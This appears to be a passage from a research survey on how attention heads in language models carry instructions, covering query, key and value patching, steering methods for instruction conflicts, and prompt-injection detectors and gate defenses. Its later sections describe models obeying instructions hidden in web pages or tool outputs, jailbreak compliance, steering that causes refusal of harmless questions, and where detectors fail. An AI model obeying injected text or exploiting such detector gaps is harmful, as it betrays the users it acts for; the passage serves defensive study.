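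This is strong evidence that the differing word acts mainly by changing how the heads mix content already there. However, it comes from one version of one model and the few instructions the model followed. It doesn't explain why the model ignored the other 81 differences.

### Queries and keys that cancel

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied a task in which objects change places. For example, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to predict what is in R. In Gemma-2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

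To find the heads that select the object, Oh and Demberg patched only attention patterns. They took the patterns from a donor prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, so that its answer was the first object mentioned. Patching the patterns of one group of heads into the original run raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control, the donor had different objects in the same arrangement, and the logit of the donor's object rose by only 0.26. The patch therefore transferred the choice of position but not the identity of the object.

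They then tested what these heads match on. Earlier work had suggested that models give each box and its object a shared code, called a binding ID. Oh and Demberg estimated the code's directions by averaging queries and keys over 100 prompts with random words, then shifted the queries, the keys or both along those directions. In the table, the attention column shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the new pair over the old pair. The answer column shows the change in the logit difference between the two pairs' objects.

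| Edit | Attention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | 1.57 |

In the last row, the query and the keys at the original position changed to the same new code, so they matched again and attention stayed where it was. If the edits had simply damaged the heads, making both should have done more damage than making either one. The answer still shifted somewhat more than in the random control, so the two edits did not cancel completely.

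Editing only the keys of the boxes moved attention almost as much as the other edits, but hardly changed the answer. Presumably the box tokens don't hold the object's name, so reading a different box token makes little difference.

The matching account fits other models less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the keys shifted attention by 1.20, changing the query shifted it by only 0.18, and changing both still shifted it by 0.98. Gemma-3 12B showed the same cancellation as the 9B model, with much smaller shifts throughout.

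### One head's content becomes another head's attention

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B an image of a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. The two runs in each pair used different images and asked about different shapes. The researchers designed each pair so that moving the request, the layout or the chosen panel would each lead to a different letter.

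They first patched heads at the word for the shape, such as "star". When they replaced the queries in eight heads with the donor's, the model looked for the donor's shape in the original image in 81.0% of 500 test pairs. When they replaced the image keys in eight heads with the donor's, it looked for the original shape in the donor's layout in 83.1%. Patching both queries and keys made the model choose the same panel as the donor in 95.0%.

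Patching the image values left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of pairs, even though these values matter. According to Gandikota and colleagues, they carry the panel's location, and the panel that the original query and keys select is in the same place in both images. A value swap can only detect content that differs between the two runs.

The location then has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The result reversed in 16 "relay" heads, where patching only the values, with the queries and keys unchanged, transferred the donor's choice of panel in 87.5% of pairs. Later heads use this information to attend to the correct panel and read its letter.

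The information one head copies can determine where a later head attends. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads control where the name mover heads attend. So if researchers swap the values in some heads and find that the values carried the effect, that finding applies only to those heads. A change of attention later in the model may still have been decisive.

### Reporting a change to the model's own activations

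In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used redirection to study whether models can report changes to their own activations. A prompt lists ten labeled words. The researchers either add a vector for a concept to the activations at one word or change nothing, then ask the model to name the affected position or answer "none". The text is the same whether or not they add the vector.

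They found one or two "router" heads in each of three models by patching whole outputs. These heads normally attend from the end of the prompt to the token just after the affected word. To test whether this attention determines the answer, Zou and colleagues put the vector at one position and set all of the router heads' attention to the token after a different word. They repeated this with six sets of labels:

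| Model | Names the redirected position | Names the true position | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 30.8% |

Qwen and Llama usually named an unaltered word, so attention in one or two heads was enough to control the reported position. The evidence from Gemma is weaker, and when the labels ran from 0 to 9 in order, Gemma named the true position more often than the redirected one.

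Whether the model reports any change depends more on a separate group of 32 "gate" heads in earlier layers. Replacing their outputs with those from an unaltered run raised the rate at which Qwen answered "none" from 37.7% to 81.5%. In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with the vector at one position, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with it at another. Qwen named the router heads' position in 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' position in 2.9%.

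Zou and colleagues also split the change in the gate heads' outputs. They subtracted either the change of pattern with the old values, or everything that involved a change of values. The table shows how often the models then named the correct position:

| Model | Nothing removed | Pattern term removed | Value terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 38.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
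| Gemma-3 12B | 83.7% | 74.1% | 13.9% |

The values seem to matter far more, but this split counts the cross term with the values. Another of their experiments suggests that the cross term matters. When they removed the part of the attention scores that came from changed keys, Gemma's accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 10 points when they removed the pattern term. Removing that part of the scores also prevents the heads from attending more to the altered content, so it removes some of the cross term too. The gate heads probably depend on both the altered content and increased attention to it.

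### Attention mass is a poor guide to influence

The total attention a group of tokens receives, often called its attention mass, is much easier to measure than a causal effect. In Motus, the two did not match. Attention to the instruction peaked in layers 24 to 28, where patching had a negligible effect. The instruction also received more attention in layer 0 than in the ten layers where patching mattered, but layer 0's patching score never exceeded 0.027.

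Another part of Motus, which processes the image and instruction together, received 61% of the attention from the action positions, compared with 33% if attention were spread evenly. Yet when Ji and colleagues replaced that part's content with content from an unrelated scene, 98% to 101% of the instruction's effect remained.

In a second robot model, OpenWAM, the correlation between attention to the distinguishing words and the success rate was −0.01 across 24 instructions and two versions of the model. The 95% interval ran from −0.25 to 0.21, so a modest relationship is possible. Training the model to follow instructions lowered attention to these words by about 21% in one case, and a different training method raised it by about 17%.

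Large weights in individual heads can be misleading in the same way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied how Gemma-3 27B prepares a rhyme. Three heads at the line break gave 95% to 99% of their attention to the last word of the line, but patching the output of any single head there had no measurable effect. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn how much to read from each earlier layer, and recommends using average weights only to identify candidate pathways.

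A small attention weight can matter if the copied vector is large or points in a direction that later layers use. A large attention weight may have no effect if the content is irrelevant, as with an attention sink, or if other heads supply the same information.

### Confounds

The most common problem is that keys and values come from the same residual vector. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, added a steering vector to a false answer in the prompt, which led models to use their stored knowledge instead. In Gemma-2 2B, this restored the true answer on up to 66% of questions from one dataset. They also measured how attention to the false answer changed, but the steering vector changes both the keys and the values at that token, so a drop in attention could have caused the new answer or just accompanied it. Swapping the keys and values separately, after the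 head has computed them, would show which happened.

Later heads can compensate for a swap, as they do for an ablation, so finding no effect from patching one head is weak evidence that the head has no role.

The sizes of the interventions must also be comparable. If a key swap changes a head's output by 20% and a value swap changes it by 2%, a difference in their effects is weak evidence about which route matters. Ji and colleagues compared the sizes directly, and Oh and Demberg used random directions of equal length. Equal size is still not a complete control, because the model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

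Finally, the result depends on what researchers measure. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patched the attention output of one layer and examined the effect with a lens, a method that translates internal activations into words. The lens showed a clear shift towards the donor's language, but the model switched to the donor's answer in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the whole residual stream at the same layer switched the answer in 29. The attention patch also raised the donor's answer relative to the alternatives, by about a seventh as much as the residual stream patch did. Counting only switched answers would have missed this effect.

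## Following instructions when instructions conflict

Chat models take instructions from several sources. The company that deploys a model writes a system message, which comes before the conversation and should take priority over the user's instructions. Suppose the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. If the model writes three, its attention heads may have given the system message too little attention, or they may have attended to it but what they copied had too little effect on the answer.

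Such failures are common. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that six leading models chose inconsistently even between conflicting rules about length or capital letters, and rarely mentioned the conflict. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models and found that current models differ by family. In most conflicts, every Qwen model followed later instructions over a policy placed first in the system message. OpenAI's gpt-oss mostly followed the policy when it acted.

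### Signs that the instruction gets through

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last prompt token to predict which of the conflicting instructions the reply would obey. The probes scored above 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and most of the rise in score came in the first ten layers. But a probe could predict that the reply would obey the user even if no attention head had read the system message.

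*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also steered the same model along directions that predict which instruction it will follow. Obedience to the system message rose from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. The steered model could obey only if the system instruction was still available to it. But steering can change the queries of later heads, so it may have worked by making those heads attend to the system message again.

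Instructions not to use a certain word provide more direct evidence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) replaced the residual stream at one position with its value from a baseline run. When the model had broken the rule, this made the forbidden word up to 15 percentage points less likely. The instruction had therefore reached that position but had made the word more likely. Patching one layer's whole attention output had smaller effects, and it can't separate the attention pattern from the copied content.

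### Three ways to raise attention to an instruction

Attention steering increases the attention that heads give to a chosen piece of text while the model runs. The three main methods all add a number to some of a head's scores.

Suppose a method multiplies the weight on each token k by m_k, then divides by the new total so that the weights sum to 1 again. Each original weight is exp(score) divided by a common total, which cancels:

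m_k · weight(k) / Σ_j m_j · weight(j) = exp(score(k) + log m_k) / Σ_j exp(score(j) + log m_j)

Multiplying a weight by 10 before renormalizing is the same as adding log 10, or about 2.3, to the score. Dividing every other token's weight by 10 has the same effect, because the weights depend only on differences between scores.

- **PASTA**, from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, multiplies the weights of all tokens outside the instruction by a small number α, usually 0.01. This adds log 0.01, or −4.6, to their scores. It does so only in selected heads, which the researchers find by steering each head separately on sample tasks.
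- **SpotLight**, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, acts on every head. If the instruction's share of the attention, ψ, is below a target, the method adds log(target / ψ) to the scores of the instruction's tokens.
- **InstABoost**, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds the same constant B to the instruction's scores in every head.

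The table shows what each rule does to three heads that start with different shares of attention on the instruction. InstABoost's constant here is log 6.

| Share before steering | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, target 30% | InstABoost, ×6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 84% | 24% | 24% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 80% |

Renormalization leaves the share slightly below SpotLight's target, although SpotLight is often described as enforcing a minimum share. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the share ends up between target / (1 + target) and the target, which is 23% to 30% here.

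The first row matters most for side effects. A head with 0.1% of its attention on the instruction probably has another job, such as reading the previous token. SpotLight moves almost a quarter of that head's attention to the instruction, while InstABoost barely changes it. PASTA avoids the problem only if its selection leaves such heads out. Making that selection by testing all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples takes over a million runs.

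### Gains and side effects

All three methods can help. PASTA raised the average score of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on four tasks from 67 to 95, or to 86 when the heads were chosen without using the task being tested. SpotLight improved seven models on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as a minimum number of words. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, followed every instruction in 51% of prompts, up from 42%. But SpotLight did not help with constraints such as being supportive, and at high targets it made models refuse harmless questions.

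InstABoost raised Llama 3 8B's success from 0.69 to 0.88 on tasks that ask for an emotional tone, but made no difference on question answering. SpotLight did better on the emotion tasks, at 0.93, but high targets made replies less relevant. When the model was told to sound sad and asked "How do you define art?", its reply described feeling sad and left out art.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply at some step, boosting multiplies the strength needed to override the instruction by

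(m · exp(B) + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, three other rules and a boost of 6, the factor is 2.25. The boost weakens all the other rules, including those that carry the user's question.

An independent test found larger costs. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B math problems with formatting instructions:

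| Method | IFEval prompts fully followed | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, default | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, default | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods. Kang and Kim chose PASTA's heads from about 10 examples per task instead of 1,000, and had to write their own version of SpotLight. Their "default" SpotLight target was 30%, but Venkateswaran and Contractor's 2026 paper uses 10%, the same as the tuned version. Still, the results show that a model can easily follow the format and get the problem wrong.

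Kang and Kim's method scales the instruction's keys, but accepts the resulting token only if its probability under the unsteered model is at least half that of that model's most likely token. The method scored 78.8% on IFEval and 86.9% on the math answers.

### Scaling what the heads copy

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces V-Steer, which changes the values instead. A model generating text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. V-Steer edits the cached values once, before generation starts, so it hardly slows the model. The paper's attention-steering implementation took 2.4 times as long per token.

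The method first measures how much each piece of text contributes, through each head, to the token the model is about to produce. For head h and a span of text A, the span attribution is

φ_h(A) = Σ_{t in A} weight_h(t) · r_yᵀ W_OV x_t

The weights come from the last prompt position, and r_y is the direction the model uses to compute the logit of the next token y. Let A be the privileged instruction and B the conflicting one. If φ_h(B) exceeds φ_h(A) by more than a small margin, V-Steer multiplies the head's value vectors by 3.5 at the tokens of A and by 0.25 at the tokens of B.

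Zeng and colleagues tested this on conflicts from *Control Illusion*, in four versions that varied the wording and the amount of detail. The table gives the range of how often each model followed the system message:

| Model | No steering | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7–11% | 79–86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9–10% | 70–76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4–18% | 75–92% |

Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message never reached more than 32%. Attention steering reached 58% to 79% but was below V-Steer in every setting.

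The choice of heads matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the heads gave 59% to 69%, while steering only the heads that V-Steer did not select gave 5% to 16%, about the same as no steering. Steering every head worked as well as steering the selected ones, but the model fell into repetition 14 times as often (still only 0.29% of replies).

V-Steer has drawbacks too. A simpler version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 66.1 to 57.6. With weaker suppression, the score fell only 1.9 points, and the model still followed the system message 61% of the time. On a broader benchmark, V-Steer raised Llama's average from 11% to 38%, but it did not help when the conflicting instruction was in text returned by a tool.

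### Why success does not identify the cause

Zeng and colleagues also examined attention in one prompt where the model was about to answer in French, contrary to the system message. Attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in later layers. They take this as a sign that misplaced attention is part of the cause.

One prompt is weak evidence, and as Laddha and colleagues point out, an instruction's source determines its position, role and label all at once. Heads that favor recent text would attend more to the user's message, which comes later, whatever its authority. In another of Zeng and colleagues' examples, some heads in one layer attended mainly to the system's instruction and the rest mainly to the user's.

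Span attribution can't settle the question because it multiplies the attention weight by the value, so a low contribution could come from a small weight or from weak content. Zeng had earlier found that the system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. That result is also partly circular, because it measures support for the token the model chose. When the model follows the user's instruction, that instruction will tend to support the chosen token more.

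The success of V-Steer has the same ambiguity. Suppose a healthy head gives the system's instruction a weight of 0.2 and copies a value of 4 from it, which adds 0.8 to the logit of the correct answer. The user's instruction adds 0.6 to the logit of a different answer. Two separate faults could let the user win:

| | Weight | Value | Contribution | After multiplying either by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
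| Head looks elsewhere | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Head copies too little | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the value by 4 repairs both faults, and so does multiplying the weight by 4, ignoring renormalization. Either edit could also help a head with neither fault if later layers had counteracted its contribution. A successful edit therefore shows that the product of weight and value can change the answer, but not which of the two was at fault.

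V-Steer also works when the model has not failed to read an instruction. In some of the test prompts, the user's message contains both instructions, one attributed to a CEO and the other to an intern. Boosting the intern's instruction and suppressing the CEO's cut Llama 3.1 8B's obedience to the CEO from 42% to 15%, but this is no reason to infer that the model had previously failed to read the intern's instruction.

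V-Steer may score higher than attention steering because it leaves the other tokens' contributions in the same head unchanged, while attention steering takes weight away from everything else in the prompt, including the question. This could explain the advantage whatever the original fault was, so the higher scores don't necessarily point to the values. Kang and Kim found the opposite ranking on IFEval, with scaling keys working better than scaling values. Their prompts didn't include a conflict between a system message and a user, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the ranking depends on the setup.

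V-Steer also doesn't keep attention fixed across the whole model, because editing the values in early heads can change where later heads attend. Some of its success may therefore come from changes in attention.

### Where the instruction is stored

Work on instruction vectors suggests that later heads may read a summary of an instruction, whereas measuring attention to the instruction's words assumes that heads read those words directly. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, gave OLMo-2 models short instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by a word. They copied the residual stream from the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, into a filler token in a prompt that contained only the word. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of next tokens.

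The full stop comes before the word, so the model must have formed this representation without information about what it would apply to. Copying two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each alone, so researchers who patch one layer at a time could underestimate the vector's effect.

To find out how later tokens use the vector, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths through the 1-billion-parameter models, following each head to the token it attended to most. The last instruction token was usually the most common starting point for paths that strongly supported the answer. The exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly ..." Most of its strongly supporting paths started at the first full stop, where the main instruction was already complete.

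In the earliest layers, the heads along these paths were nearly the same for different instructions, but in later layers they differed. The researchers conclude that the vector determines which circuit processes the word. *Weight Patching* (2026) suggests a similar order, in which neurons in early layers carry features of the instruction and heads in middle layers gather them.

If system messages work this way, a model could follow one while giving almost no attention to most of the message's words. Low attention to the words would then be poor evidence that the model hadn't read the message, and researchers would also have to measure attention to the punctuation and any markers after it. But the path tracing takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why heads attend to the full stop. The study also used one instruction at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when two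 vectors conflict.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The patching methods from the previous section could separate the two explanations. A researcher would need pairs of prompts with the same system message and the same number of tokens, such as one where the user asks for French and one where the user makes a compatible request. The model should disobey the system message in the first and obey it in the second. The test would then have four parts:

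1. Put the attention patterns from the obedient run into the disobedient one, but keep the disobedient run's values. If the model now obeys, the change in attention was sufficient.
2. Keep the disobedient run's patterns and put in the obedient run's values for the system message. If the model obeys, the change in content was sufficient.
3. Repeat both swaps in the other direction, because the effects of pattern and values may not add up.
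4. As a control, take the patterns from a run whose system message asks for something else, such as German instead of English. If the patch only redirects attention, the model should answer in English.

Oh and Demberg used this kind of control when they patched patterns in their study of objects and boxes, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* compared pattern patches with whole-output patches. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for conflicts between system and user messages.

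*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) is the closest attempt, but it studies a different failure, in which models forget sounds from earlier in a conversation. The researchers increased attention to the relevant turn or removed attention to the other user turns, but neither change reliably improved the failed answers. Restoring a deep-layer representation from a clean run corrected most of them.

This favors the view that the needed information was missing or damaged, but the two interventions weren't equally strong. The researchers changed attention only in the last layer, where the change may have come too late to matter, and the restored representation could include information that earlier heads had failed to collect. In the robot model that Ji and colleagues studied, by contrast, the instruction worked through the keys, though the robot followed those instructions.

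## Injected prompts: attention as a sign and as a cause

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model should only process. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to send an email. The model receives the request and the page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the architecture marks which part it should obey. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected instruction.

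### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. In Llama 3 8B, some heads attended strongly to the original instruction when the data was clean, but shifted much of that attention to an injected instruction when the data contained one. They call this the distraction effect, and it was larger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

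Their detector first adds up each head's attention from the last token to the original instruction:

A_h = Σ_{k in instruction} weight_h(last, k)

Most heads show no clear effect, so Hung and colleagues select a few using 30 random sentences, each with and without a simple injection. A head qualifies if

mean_clean − 4 · sd_clean > mean_injected + 4 · sd_injected

where the means and standard deviations are those of A_h. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on clean prompts and 0.30 on injected ones. With standard deviations of 0.03, it qualifies, because 0.48 is more than 0.42. With standard deviations of 0.05, it doesn't. About 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B pass, or roughly three. The average of A_h over the selected heads is the focus score, and a low score signals an attack. The released code instead divides each head's attention to the instruction by its attention to the instruction and data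 together, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out.

Detection studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean prompt. Guessing scores 0.5, and Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 with five models on two sets of mostly short prompts.

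Hung and colleagues present the shift in attention as the reason models follow injected instructions. But their evidence is a correlation, since they didn't change the attention to see whether the answer would change.

### Present or obeyed

Models resist many injections, so a detector that rejects every injected prompt also blocks tasks that the model would have completed correctly. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore train two probes on the same measurements, which they take while the model reads the prompt. For each head, they compute

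ρ_h = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

The existence probe learns to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The breach probe is trained only on injected prompts and learns to separate those the model obeys from those it resists. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes give a high score.

The probes rely on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe uses about 10 heads, most of which attend less to the instruction when there is an injection. The breach probe uses 100 to 300. When the model obeys the injection, about half of these attend less to the instruction and the rest attend more.

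The existence probe and Attention Tracker both had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. With the two most protective system prompts, Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 attacks in a sentiment task, yet the existence probe flagged every one. Attention in the probe's heads had still moved towards the injected text, so this shift is not enough to make the model comply. Across models and tasks, the existence score predicted obedience with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

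With the baseline prompt for the sentiment task, BASIS wrongly rejected 12.4% of the attacks that Qwen3-8B would have resisted. Only 1.6% of all attacks both got past BASIS and succeeded.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, also separated obeyed attacks from resisted ones. They compared Attention Tracker with PIShield, which trains a classifier on the residual stream at the last prompt token to detect whether an injection is present. The table gives the AUROC for each group of attacks against the same 1,000 clean prompts:

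| Model and detector | Obeyed attacks | Resisted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Attention Tracker | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Gemma-4-26B, PIShield | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Here Attention Tracker was much better at detecting attacks that worked than attacks the model resisted, whereas in the tests by Qin and colleagues it detected both equally reliably. The two studies used different models, prompts and attacks, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. But a low focus score evidently doesn't mean the same thing in every setting.

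Gupta and Tembey suggest that attention tracks success because a model has to use information from the injected text to follow it. That is plausible, but earlier layers might instead have selected the injected task before later heads attend to its details.

### Closing the gates on untrusted text

Changing the attention directly is a better test of whether it matters. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, do this with learned gates. The system that builds the prompt labels each token as trusted (such as the user's request), untrusted (such as a web page) or template (the markers of the chat format). Each head then has a gate g for every pair of labels, which changes its attention score before the softmax:

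new score(q, k) = score(q, k) + log σ(g)

The function σ turns g into a number between 0 and 1. As with the attention steering methods in the previous section, adding the logarithm of σ(g) to the score multiplies the attention weight by σ(g) before renormalization. If a head splits its attention equally between the request and an injected instruction, and σ(g) is 1 for the request and 0.1 for the instruction, the weights become 0.91 and 0.09.

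Training changes only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example has a user instruction, an injected instruction and two replies, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the first reply more likely relative to the second.

The table shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B in three benchmarks where the model works as an agent, using tools that may return injected text:

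| Benchmark | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed without an attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.1% → 0.9% | 53.7% → 58.5% |
| AgentDyn | 18.5% → 1.4% | 33.7% → 18.3% |
| WASP | 7.6% → 1.4% | 66.5% → 62.2% |

The gates also worked against attackers optimized to defeat defenses, cutting the highest success rate from 99% to 1% in Llama and from 97% to 10% in gpt-oss-20b. Attackers with full access to gpt-oss-20b's weights could still reach a 50% success rate, but they needed about three times as much computation to do so.

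Llama's score on ordinary exam questions fell only slightly, from 56.3% to 54.8% on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples in the prompt. Llama did much worse on AgentDyn, completing little more than half as many tasks as before. Gupta and Tembey note that this benchmark includes helpful instructions in outside material. This may explain the drop, because a gate that blocks harmful instructions in a tool's output could block useful ones too.

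Shilov and colleagues also tried the same reduction in every head of gpt-oss-20b, without training. The first column gives the factor applied to the weights on untrusted text before renormalization, and the results are from AgentDojo:

| Weights on untrusted text | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.8% | 53.6% |
| × 0.24 | 11.1% | 60.8% |
| × 0.09 | 1.5% | 50.8% |
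| × 0.04 | Below 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Learned gates | 1.1% | 59.6% |

Attack success falls steadily as attention to untrusted text falls, which is good evidence that attention causally affects compliance. The learned gates preserve more of the model's usefulness because they treat heads differently, and a minority of the gates raise attention to untrusted text. In a test where the model should warn the user about injected emails, keeping only those gates raised the rate of correct warnings from 11.0% to 28.2%. With all the gates active, the rate was 3.1%, so the full defense made the model less likely to report an attack.

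### What the gates isolate

In a single head, the gates isolate the attention pattern, because the weights that determine what the head copies stay fixed. They don't isolate it across the whole model, because a gate in an early layer changes what that layer writes to the residual stream, which changes the queries, keys and values of later heads. Shilov and colleagues saw signs of such a change when they used probes to estimate each token's role. In these estimates, the injected text looked less like the user's own words when the gates were active.

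As with V-Steer, success doesn't show what originally went wrong, because closing a gate would also help if a head attended normally but copied too much. The experiment shows that reducing attention to untrusted text can prevent compliance, but not that a shift in attention causes an unprotected model to comply.

The evidence that attention is a cause is weaker for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that adding a number to the attention scores of important heads had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance with jailbreaks. Removing the heads' entire outputs worked much better, but this also removes the content they copy.

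### Patching layer by layer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers that control compliance. They gave models the role of customer service agent for a fictional company and added instructions to abandon it. When a model complied, they reran the prompt and, in one layer, replaced the residual stream at the last prompt token with its average from prompts where the model had resisted. The flip rate is the share of these reruns in which the model resisted.

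In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the flip rate stayed low through layer 18 and peaked at about 92% in layer 24. Averages from harmless prompts or from other complying runs had much smaller effects, as did random vectors of matched size. The peak was also in the last 40% of the layers in the other four models. Yet a simple classifier could detect the injection from the first layer on, long before patching could change the outcome.

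They then patched the parts of layer 24 separately:

| What they replaced in layer 24 | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| The whole residual stream | 90.5% |
| The attention output only | 21.4% |
| The MLP output only | 21.4% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a point of leverage rather than the place where the model first computes whether to comply.

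We can infer little about attention's overall role from its low figure, because the figure covers only one layer and heads in earlier layers could have written most of the signal. Attention must have carried the injected instruction to the last token at some point, since no other part of a transformer moves information between positions. Patching the attention output replaces the pattern and the copied content together, so even a high figure could not have separated their effects. Swapping the pattern and the values separately would show which of the two differs between obeyed and resisted injections, but neither this study nor *Heads of Security* did this.

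The result is also narrower than the name "prompt injection" suggests, because in most of the study's prompts the instruction was in the user's own message. On 600 prompts with the instruction inside retrieved text, the flip rate reached 43.3%, but a random vector did equally well. Averages from the simpler prompts worked better, flipping 95.5% of 44 cases of this kind. In tests with agents, patching a single token did no better than the random control in any layer.

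### Why a symptom can be enough

A detector can work without measuring the cause of compliance. Suppose early layers identify a sentence as an instruction, which both draws attention to it and makes the model more likely to follow it. Attention would then be a useful warning sign even if changing the attention didn't change the answer. But attention also depends on other things, such as the length of the data, which makes it a less reliable sign.

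Suppose the exponentiated scores of the instruction's tokens add up to 20, each harmless data token adds 0.05, and an injection adds 15. The table shows the instruction's share of the attention:

| Length of data | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.17 | 0.15 |

A threshold of 0.65 classifies every short text correctly but flags every long one. In the long texts, the injection also changes the share so little that ordinary variation could hide the change. Hung and colleagues found that length made little difference, but the tool outputs in AgentDojo are much longer than the prompts in one of their two test sets.

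Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on such outputs. They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each a weight:

w_h = (mean_injected − mean_clean) / (variance_injected + variance_clean)

A small constant keeps the division stable. A head whose attention to the instruction rises during an attack gets a positive weight, whereas Attention Tracker discards such heads. The table gives AUROC averaged over five models, with the detectors fitted either on the original random sentences or on examples from the same source as the test:

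| Test set | Tracker, random sentences | AttnDA, random sentences | Tracker, same source | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo. AttnDA did well only after training on AgentDojo itself, so attention still contained a signal, but it differed from the one found with random sentences. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads had positive weights on AgentDojo, meaning they attended more to the original instruction during an attack. The evidence is limited because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo examples.

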